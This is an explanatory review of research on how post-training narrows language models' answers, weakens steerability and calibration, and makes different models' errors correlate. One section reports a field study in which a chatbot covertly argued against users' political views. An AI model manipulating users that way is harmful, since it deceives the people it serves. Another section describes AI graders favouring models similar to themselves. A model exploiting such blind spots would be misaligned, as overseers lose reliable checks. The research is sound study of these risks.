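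These models are several generations old, and they answered by choosing a letter. The results show that early post-training reduced distributional pluralism on survey questions. They are weaker evidence about steerability, since the base models were not very steerable either.

### Training a model towards one side

A narrow default can be acceptable. A model can suggest a recipe with meat to someone who has stated no preference, provided it switches once the person mentions being vegan. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) therefore studies two possible losses separately. Default collapse means a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for any. Steerability loss means instructions to take another perspective stop working.

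The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each one describes an everyday decision and offers two actions, one for each end of a cultural-value dimension. For example, one question about uncertainty offers a choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open. The other dimensions are deference to authority, individualism against collectivism, achievement against care, long-term against short-term thinking, and indulgence against restraint. Both actions in each question are reasonable, so making a model unable to choose one of them doesn't correct an error.

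For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, for a total of twelve copies per model. They trained each copy on 219 to 254 questions, always treating the same side as the right answer. They held out the remaining questions for testing, including every question about work or family. The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1.

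They then ran three tests at many points during training:

- In the default test, the prompt gave no perspective.
- In the steering test, it described one end of the dimension as a principle and ordered the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed each end when told to.
- In the recognition test, the prompt described one end and asked which of the two actions matched it. Again, the model had to be right about both ends.

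The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 with supervised fine-tuning, averaged over the twelve copies. The last row comes from a repair described below.

| Stage | Picks the trained side by default | Steerable | Recognises both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

(The first figure has to be 50% because the average includes training towards both ends.) The trained models picked the same side almost every time, even when told to pick the other. The effect was as strong on questions about work and family, which were not in the training data, so the models had learned a general leaning rather than a list of answers.

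With DPO, the default collapsed almost completely at every strength of the KL penalty. But steerability and recognition both stayed above 80% when the penalty's weight was 2, and fell below 25% when it was 0.05. (The paper's β is the inverse of this weight.) A developer can therefore give a model a firm default without making it unable to take the other side.

A sizeable minority can also have little effect on a model's default answer after RLHF. Dierking and colleagues flipped the preferred answer on a random 25% of the training questions before fitting the reward model. With the weakest KL penalty, the trained model still picked the majority's side on 93% of test questions, about the same as with unanimous labels. When they flipped 45%, that share fell to 70%.

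Steerability fell less in free-form answers than in the multiple-choice test. The researchers removed the two options, asked Llama-3.1 to explain its view in a few sentences, and had another model rate the stance from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced. The default stance moved from 4.0 to 6.1 in the direction of training, although the model had never trained on prose. Its score for following a prompt to argue the opposite side fell from 6.3 to 5.1. It still argued for the requested side, but less firmly, at a stage when it almost never chose that side's option in the multiple-choice test.

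The RLHF results are harder to interpret. After training, the models put on average less than half of their probability on the two answer letters, so the multiple-choice scores cover only a minority of their likely responses. In free-form answers, models with the weakest KL penalty were more steerable than some with a stronger one, the reverse of the DPO result. Each setting also had only one training run.

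### Unable to recognise a view, or unwilling to express it?

Steering can fail because a model doesn't recognise which answer fits the requested view, or because it recognises the answer but gives another. Dierking and colleagues used the recognition test to tell these failures apart. Recognition fell at about the same rate as steerability. Steering rarely worked on questions where a model failed the recognition test, and models recognised the fitting answer but gave another on only a smaller set of questions. Dierking and colleagues conclude that refusal explains little of the loss.

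But the recognition scores may not mean that the model had lost its knowledge of the other side. Random guessing on both recognition prompts would get both right about 25% of the time. Llama-3.1 scored well below that, at 11%, which suggests that it often picked the trained side's action whichever principle the prompt described. Training on pairs of actions may have made the model tend to choose one kind of action from any pair. The free-form answers fit this reading, since a model that couldn't identify a position would struggle to argue for it.

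The repair was also quick. The researchers fine-tuned the collapsed Llama-3.1 models only on recognition questions with correct answers, covering both ends of the dimension. After a few updates, recognition and steerability were both above 90%. Most copies kept their trained default, although one of the twelve now chose the trained side only 35% of the time. The training included no steering prompts, but the recognition prompts were worded very similarly to them, and Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may account for some of the improvement.

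A second experiment complicates the link between recognition and steering. It used the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans on Pew survey questions as the two sides. One-sided training reduced steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Training on recognition then raised the scores to 66% and 64%, so it restored steerability even though a loss of recognition hadn't caused the drop.

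The experiments show that one-sided training can damage steerability, but they don't measure how much damage ordinary post-training does. The researchers say they didn't design the experiments to describe deployed models. Developers combine many objectives and train models extensively to follow instructions, which might preserve steerability. Dierking and colleagues cite some evidence from released models. *Spectrum Tuning*, by Sorensen and other researchers, found that instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks.

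Recognition also fails outside this setting. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) built a test from 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics, with each opinion rewritten in five ways in the style of Reddit comments. In one task, a model reads a paragraph that mixes several opinions and counts the distinct ones. Leading models tended to count too many. They also misread concessions, such as "a ban would hurt some shops, but the air would be cleaner", which mentions an objection while supporting the ban. The test measures how well models understand other people's arguments, and the results don't show whether post-training caused the errors.

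### Several views in one answer

A fall in sampled diversity might also mean that each answer has become more complete. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on disputed yes-or-no questions and on open-ended requests for information or advice. On the disputed questions, the vocabulary overlap between two answers from the same model rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model, but the chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long.

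GPT-4 then sorted five answers per question into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both. By this measure, distributional pluralism had fallen and Overton pluralism had risen.

Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had dropped anything useful. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of its content appeared in the chat model's answer. The missing content mostly came from base-model answers that GPT-4 rated as unhelpful. This is good evidence that much of the lost variety came from poor answers, though GPT-4 may have underrated unusual views.

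*Modular Pluralism* (2024) used separate models for different communities and another to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to teach one small model to present several perspectives by itself. Preference training can therefore increase Overton pluralism if its reward favours covering several views. However, Sorensen and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer assertive answers, so ordinary raters may not provide that reward.

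The finding doesn't extend to short answers. A model that has to reply with one letter, or label a comment as acceptable or not, has no room for a second view. Lake and colleagues didn't study survey-style questions about opinions and identity, so their results don't contradict those of Santurkar and colleagues. Room for a second view also doesn't guarantee one. The models that Dierking and colleagues trained had a few sentences in which to answer, and they still leaned strongly to one side. (The prompt did ask them to explain their view, which invites a one-sided reply.)

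Advice is an intermediate case. Suppose people ask whether to take a job abroad or stay near an ailing parent. A long answer can explain the reasons for each choice. But if the model always concludes "take the job", it describes the view of people who put family first without ever recommending what follows from that view. A classifier that checks whether an answer includes both sides could count this as pluralism. The rating scale that Dierking and colleagues used would not, because it scores an answer by the side it finally takes.

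An agent, meaning a model that acts on a user's behalf, has even less room to represent disagreement. It can describe the merits of a flexible ticket and a cheap one, but it can only buy one of them. Choosing at random in proportion to public preferences would serve many users badly. The user needs an agent that follows a stated preference, or asks when it doesn't know, so steerability matters more here than the other kinds of pluralism. None of these studies measured steerability in agents, since even the CDEval models only wrote about decisions. If one-sided training also weakens steerability in agents, an agent could buy the wrong ticket, and an Overton-style explanation beforehand wouldn't make up for that.

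### Should a model mirror opinion at all?

Santurkar and colleagues warned developers not to treat their survey scores as a target. A model that reproduces people's opinions also reproduces their prejudices, and no single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

The case for matching opinion shares is clearest when a model stands in for a population, for example when a researcher uses it to test a survey. A model that gives only the most common answer would mislead the researcher about everyone else. Sorensen and colleagues also argue that preference training treats disagreement as noise around an average preference, and so discards information about what people value.

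A random draw from public opinion is less attractive to someone seeking an answer. If a fifth of a population wrongly believes that a vaccine causes a disease, a model that mirrors the population will give that wrong answer to a fifth of those who ask. Sorensen and colleagues note that a general assistant has no obvious population to mirror, and that for many open-ended questions nobody has data on how often people would give each answer.

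Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones to limit pluralism to questions without a settled answer. However, both definitions depend on how many people hold a view as well as on the evidence for it. A false view could therefore be classed as correct if an overwhelming majority held it. A harmful view with a significant following would count as reasonable unless the developer ruled it out for another reason, such as safety, which they allow. They also recognise that a badly drawn window of reasonable answers produces false balance by presenting a weak position as equal to a strong one. They suggest stating how much support each view has or how certain it is, though they say that models at the time struggled to do this.

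Santurkar and colleagues argue that a model's refusal to answer itself expresses an opinion, presumably because it depends on someone's judgement about which questions are contentious. Refusal rates on the survey questions were also as low as 1–2% for the preference-trained models in their study, even though developers had encouraged these models to stay out of contentious issues.

Steerability gives users more say in which views a model expresses, but it has drawbacks. A model that adopts any requested view can reinforce what its user already believes, and if the request names a broad group, the answer may be a stereotype of that group. Developers still have to decide which perspectives are off limits.

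Developers also need steerability for their own purposes, even if they reject opinion-matching. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. Dierking and colleagues point out that to follow such a specification, a model must identify which rule applies to each case. A model with a fixed response to every question about authority, for example, would follow a rule on the subject only when the rule happened to match that response.

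### Setting a target for stances

For developers who do want control over how often each view appears, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses a target distribution q over stances, and training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,q),$$

where $p_\pi$ is the share of the model's answers that express each stance and λ sets how strongly the target counts. The first two terms are ordinary RLHF. If each answer expresses exactly one stance s, the best solution has

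$$p^*(s)\propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-w}\,q(s)^{w},\qquad w=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the distribution of stances that ordinary RLHF would produce. Suppose RLHF would give a 99–1 split and the target is 50–50. With λ equal to β, the result is 91–9. With λ nine times as large as β, it is 61–39. Within each stance, the answers keep the relative probabilities that RLHF would have given them, so the model can still learn which arguments for a position are better.

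The extra term also keeps the model from giving only one side's answers when the KL penalty becomes very weak. Suppose every answer on one side earns 1 point more reward than every answer on the other, with λ = 1 and a 50–50 target. As β approaches zero, the split approaches 73–27 instead of 100–0.

Another language model first checks whether a prompt is relevant to the value dimension, then rates the stance of each sampled answer from 1 to 7. The training software tracks recent ratings and gives each answer a bonus of λ log(q/p̂), where q is the target share of answers with that rating and p̂ is the recent share. With λ = 1 and a target of 25% for rating 6, an answer rated 6 gains about 1.6 points if only 5% of recent answers had that rating, and loses about 0.7 if 50% did.

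Dierking and colleagues tested the method in two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each run rewarded one side of one value dimension and set a target mix of stances for another. In the first run, the probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target mix on deference to authority fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the divergence on individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The model can therefore learn a strong preference on one subject while its stances on another move closer to a chosen mix, although neither run reached its target.

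The practical version is weaker than the formula because it pools answers across all the relevant prompts instead of matching the target on each one. A model could defer to authority on every question about work, reject it on every question about family, and still hit a 50–50 target. Employees who object to deference would then never see their view in the model's answers about work. Dierking and colleagues defend pooling by arguing that the mix across prompts is what matters in deployment, but that argument seems a poor fit for cases where people disagree about the same question.

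Both targets also gave no weight to level 4, which covers answers that take both sides seriously. On individualism, much of the improvement came from a fall in these middle answers from 24% to 14%. Training for a spread of stances thus reduced the share of balanced answers, which Lake and colleagues treated as a strength of the chat model. A developer could avoid this by choosing a target that gives more weight to middle answers. The researchers leave open how to choose targets and whether the method preserves steerability.

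In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match the public's answer shares on Santurkar and colleagues' survey questions. Training reduced the model's average distance from public opinion from 0.22 to 0.13 on unseen questions. Adjusting the untrained model's temperature reduced it to 0.17 with a single setting for all questions, and to 0.11 with the best setting for each question. Temperature changes how widely a model spreads its probability across answers but not how it ranks them, so correcting the spread was enough to match the gain from training. But finding the best setting for each question required knowing the public's answers in advance, while the fine-tuned model didn't need them for new questions. Training can also have side effects. When Jo trained another copy of the model to match answers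 from the game show *Family Feud*, it became less creative on unrelated tasks.

A target can also come from the annotators who supply preference data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a small weighted set. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score it higher. The developer trains a separate language model with each reward model, and can show users all the resulting answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random according to the weights. The researchers prove that a developer can remove extreme reward models with a limited loss of accuracy. But they define a reward model as extreme if it often conflicts with the annotators' preferences, so this test would remove one that reflected a rare but correct view and keep one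 that reflected a harmful view most annotators shared.

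## What happens when many people use models that give similar answers?

An adviser who always recommends the job abroad does limited harm if people have many advisers to choose from. The harm could be greater if millions of people consult a handful of models that all recommend the same job. This worry combines three claims: that different models resemble one another, that people who use them come to write or think more alike, and that groups therefore make worse judgements. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the next. Writers who get similar plots from models could still develop them differently, and a thousand people could give the same answer because it is correct.

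### How alike are different models?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored pairs of answers by the similarity of their embeddings, where 1 means identical. For answers from the same model, the average similarity for a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

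Comparing answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests is a weak test, because two descriptions of an iPhone case will share vocabulary whoever writes them. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs still had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some of the similarity between models therefore remains under the stricter comparison, but much of it comes from answering the same request.

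The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two visible groups, one around rivers and a smaller one around weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. They conclude that the two-group description is wrong, which seems right, but it is still concerning that 90% of answers used the same metaphor. When they tested newer models on 12 subjects, time was also among those with the least varied answers.

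People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so they might favour the metaphor as heavily as the models do. Neither team has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but set it aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared people and models on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

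Not all requests to models are creative. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) studied factual content on a larger scale. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, using the same 200 prompt templates for each topic. A language model split the resulting 1.7 million answers into about 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

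The score is $e^{H}$, where H is the entropy of the distribution of claims. It is the number of equally common claims that would have the same entropy. Four equally common claims score 4, but if one of the four makes up 97% and the others 1% each, the score is 1.2. Averaged over topics, the top 40 pages from a Google search scored 3,110, and GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621.

(The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), a press release, describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google. Search is 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 16% less varied than search.)

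Wright and colleagues found that variety increased over successive releases in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This is evidence against the idea that models are steadily becoming more uniform. It doesn't show that post-training has stopped reducing their variety, because they compared finished assistants with older ones, not with their base models.

Smaller models often gave more varied answers than larger ones. Medium-sized models averaged about 910 points for variety, while small models scored 219 points higher than that and large models 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so return to the same material. Errors may also contribute to the difference, because the score counts false claims as variety.

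### Is web search a fair comparison?

Forty web pages usually have many authors, while a model is a single source. That difference is arguably what matters for a whole population, because people who ask one model instead of reading many authors lose access to claims that only some of those authors make.

But few people read 40 pages. Someone who searches may open one or two of the top results, and others who type the same words will see much the same list. Each model's score pools its answers to 200 different prompts. The study therefore compares how much variety each source can supply, not how much people read. Measuring the variety people read would require weighting each page by how often people open it, which would probably lower the score for search.

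Other choices in the comparison favour the models. Wright and colleagues searched only for the topic's name, from the United States, and stopped at 40 pages. Their sample also captured a smaller share of the claims available through search than of the claims the models could produce, so they consider the measured gap a minimum.

The gap also depends on whether the model can search. When the researchers gave models passages from the top 20 search results, the average score rose from about 940 to 1,600. The United States was among the countries whose topics benefited most. In a separate comparison with Wikipedia, the models' claims reflected the English edition more than the local-language one for five of eight countries. People in those countries could receive a varied set of claims and still miss much of what local writers consider important.

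### Do people who use models write more alike?

Early experiments suggest that people's writing becomes more alike. Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Essays by different people became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. The added similarity came mainly from the text that InstructGPT contributed. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the study doesn't show that their thinking became more uniform.

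People who use the same model can end up with similar ideas even if they don't copy its text. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, let some short-story writers see ideas from a language model. Readers rated these stories as more creative, so each writer had a good reason to accept the help, but the stories were more alike than those of unaided writers. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, found that different users' ideas were more similar when they brainstormed with ChatGPT than when they used another creativity tool.

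A larger experiment had the opposite result. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 participants example ideas before asking for their own. Groups that saw many AI-generated examples produced more varied ideas than groups that saw only examples from earlier participants, although the individual ideas were no more creative. The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the difference between the experiments. People also imitate examples written by other people, so AI ideas can add variety when participants would otherwise see only other people's ideas. They are more likely to reduce variety when people would otherwise think alone.

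### Do models make people's opinions more alike?

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. (In standard deviations, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, a roughly tenfold difference.)

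The result makes it less likely that everyday use of a slanted chatbot quickly changes people's politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models changed people's opinions when researchers told them to argue a side, but that ordinary informational conversations had no measurable effect.

Neither finding rules out slower or subtler convergence. People may rarely discuss a given policy with a chatbot, and they may resist political arguments while accepting a model's choice of plot, phrase or holiday destination. A small effect could also matter if every model pushed people in the same direction. Friends who argue about politics push one another in different directions, so their effects on public opinion partly cancel, but a shared one-point shift would not. The covert chatbot argued against whatever each participant already believed, so it didn't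 create a shared shift.

### Why shared errors weaken a second opinion

Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and a user takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as one model alone.

The same reasoning applies to averages. If N estimates have equally large errors and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times that of a single estimate. The group is therefore worth only

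$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.7, ten estimates are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand are worth hardly more, since the limit is 1/ρ.

Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

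More accurate models agreed more often. On the smaller leaderboard, the researchers' regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would share 74% of their wrong answers. If the models came from the same company, that figure would be only about 2 percentage points higher. Buying a second model from another supplier may therefore provide less protection than it seems. Part of this trend could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models would agree on correct answers that were marked wrong.

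Random choice can also be too low a baseline for agreement. Suppose one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, and models that err pick the three wrong options with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. When two such models both err, they would agree 54% of the time even if they chose independently, compared with 33% if they chose at random. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a related argument that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than their accuracy scores predict, even if neither has influenced the other. The choice of baseline matters for explaining why models agree, but it matters less to someone who wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, because the check fails when both models make the same mistake, whatever the reason.

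Such checks are common in AI development, where one model often grades another's answers. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a similarity score that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

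Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree. On two-option questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree 82% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 91% of the time, κ is 0.5.

All nine graders in the study gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model got 41% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model got 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If this trend continues, AI graders will become less likely to notice failures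 that people have also missed, while developers come to rely on those graders more.

Shared judgements also affect the people whom models assess. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked them at random. This exclusion is a problem to the extent that the shared ranking is wrong, since firms that all ranked applicants perfectly would interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%. The models' differences from human ratings did correlate strongly, at about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies.

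### Alignment training or shared data?

These correlations could come from preference training, from overlap in the text companies use to train their base models, or from both. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of one training step, DPO, by comparing versions of Tulu 3 before and after it. The models answered questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong option. After DPO, the correlation between the errors of separate copies of the model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. Later reinforcement learning made little difference.

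The study is small, with 50 questions per trial, but its result is what a loss of output diversity would produce, since copies that always give the same answer always fail together. After post-training, errors from different model families correlated at 0.40, but Begin and colleagues didn't measure this correlation before post-training, so the study doesn't show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike.

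The two causes can reinforce each other. Suppose the base models of two companies both choose a river 60% of the time and a thief 40% of the time, because they learned from similar text. Their answers match 52% of the time. If each company's post-training then sharpens the split to 95–5 in favour of the river, the answers match 90.5% of the time. If one company's post-training favours the thief by 95–5 instead, they match only 9.5% of the time. Sharpening therefore makes the models agree more often only when something else, such as shared data or similar raters, leads them to favour the same answer.

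There is little direct evidence on how much each cause contributes. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that models mainly amplify patterns that already dominate the training data, with alignment training as a secondary cause, but doesn't measure either effect. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models' text and code were less varied than the source data for the same tasks, so the data can't explain all of the narrowing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests shared data, human feedback and similar architectures as causes without testing them. Those correlations also need a baseline, because the paper defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and by that measure two forecasters who answer 50% to every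 question would have perfectly correlated errors.

Some ways to reduce correlated errors don't require retraining. Begin and colleagues simulated a prediction market in which ten copies of a Llama model traded on the answers. The market was right 68% of the time, no better than a single copy at 70%, and markets with up to 40 copies did no better. Giving each copy a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation of errors from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Mixing two model families reduced it to 0.40.

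Lower correlation doesn't always make up for lower accuracy, however. By the formula above, ten copies of the larger Tulu 3 were equivalent to about 1.9 independent forecasters before DPO and 1.3 afterwards. But DPO also raised the accuracy of a single copy from 68% to 78%. A majority vote of three independent models that are each right 68% of the time would be right about 76% of the time, so a single copy of the post-DPO model would still do slightly better.

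## Do sampled answers still show how uncertain the model is?

DPO made separate copies of Tulu 3 more likely to fail on the same questions. The same change affects anyone who asks one model a question several times to find out how sure it is. Differing answers give the user a reason to doubt them, but if training has made the answers all alike, the user sees full agreement whether the model is right or wrong.

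### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, sort the usual methods into three kinds:

- Software can read the probability that the model gave to its answer. This works well when the answer is one letter. Longer answers are harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" share the probability of what is really one answer.
- A user can sample many answers and count how often the most common one appears. If 12 out of 16 answers are Paris, the confidence is 75%.
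- The prompt can ask the model to state a probability in words or figures.

The three can disagree. A model might answer Paris 16 times out of 16 and state a confidence of 60% each time.

Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The standard measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare each bin's average confidence c with its accuracy a:

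$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,|a_m-c_m|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total.

Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions, and its 16 samples for each question always agree. Its confidence is then 100% on every question, so it is overconfident by 30 points and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. A second model is also right on 70% of questions, but its samples don't always agree. On half the questions, they agree 90% of the time and the model is right 90% of the time. On the other half, both figures are 50%. Its ECE is zero, and a user can tell from the level of agreement which half to check.

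A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence. A model that reports 70% for every question would also have an ECE of zero in this example, without showing which answers are more likely to be wrong. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for the model that always reports 70% and 0.74 for the model whose agreement varies.

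### Why rewarding correct answers removes doubt

Base models are often calibrated without being trained for it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain this through the base model's training objective, which penalises it for giving low probability to the text that follows. Suppose that on some group of questions a model gives its most likely answer 70% probability, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability from those answers to others would reduce the penalty, so training should make that correction. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction would reduce the penalty. They conjecture that training does find these corrections, but expect this to hold only when the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

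A reward for correct answers favours always giving the most likely answer, even when the model is uncertain. For example, on a group of questions that a model can't tell apart, its first choice might be right 70% of the time and its second choice 30%. If it samples the two in those proportions, it is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, compared with 70% if it always gives its first choice. Its samples then agree completely, even though it has no more information than before. This makes a single answer more accurate, but someone who took the most common of many samples from the original model would already have had the better answer, along with a 70–30 split showing how far to trust it.

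This reward still allows variety among correct responses, but the final answers may not vary. For example, a model could use five different derivations and give the same number each time.

That certainty may be justified on the training problems, since the model can learn to solve them correctly. But the certainty carries over to new problems. Ma and colleagues point out that a model's probabilities change smoothly between similar questions, while the correct answer can change abruptly.

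Reasoning before answering adds another distortion. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) found that the probability of the final answer was badly overconfident, because the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning. That probability then mostly reflects whether the answer matches the reasoning, which may itself be wrong.

### Methods that need the samples to disagree

Self-consistency is a method that samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common final answer. Semantic entropy uses the same samples to measure doubt. Software groups G answers into clusters $C_k$ with the same meaning and computes

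$$H=-\sum_k \frac{|C_k|}{G}\log\frac{|C_k|}{G}.$$

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes grouping mathematics answers by whether their final answers match, and free-form answers by whether a separate model judges that they imply one another. If 16 answers split into groups of eight, four and four, the semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. If all 16 agree, it is zero. A developer can treat a high value as a warning that the model is making something up.

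Collapse affects the two methods differently. In the 70–30 example, training makes the model give the majority answer every time, so self-consistency wastes computing power but the user still gets the better answer. Semantic entropy no longer measures uncertainty, because it is zero both for the 70% of questions that the model gets right and for the 30% that it gets wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found something close to this in two small Qwen models. The researchers drew 256 responses per question and measured the entropy of the final answers. Reinforcement learning lowered it at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model had almost never solved. Much of the new agreement on the hardest questions was therefore agreement on wrong answers. (Some training methods use low semantic entropy as the reward itself, after which it can hardly serve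 as an independent check.)

### Measurements before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report contains the best-known early comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. Its calibration curves plot how often answers were right against the probability the model gave them. The base model was well calibrated, and the post-trained model was much less so. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post by researchers at the company Conjecture, had argued that RLHF narrows models no more than other fine-tuning does. The researchers later added a note acknowledging that the GPT-4 result was an example of RLHF lowering entropy.

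Nakkiran and colleagues tested agreement among samples on a much larger scale. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. For each question, they drew 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They measured confidence as the share of answers in the largest group, and counted the model as right if that group was right.

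Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. Three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model help to identify the cause. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than one that had also gone through DPO. That fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of objective as base training.

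The results for step-by-step reasoning are less consistent. Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics questions were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the next. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on grade-school problems, but they were overconfident on harder ones. Sharpening can therefore improve calibration when a model's sampled answers vary more than its accuracy warrants.

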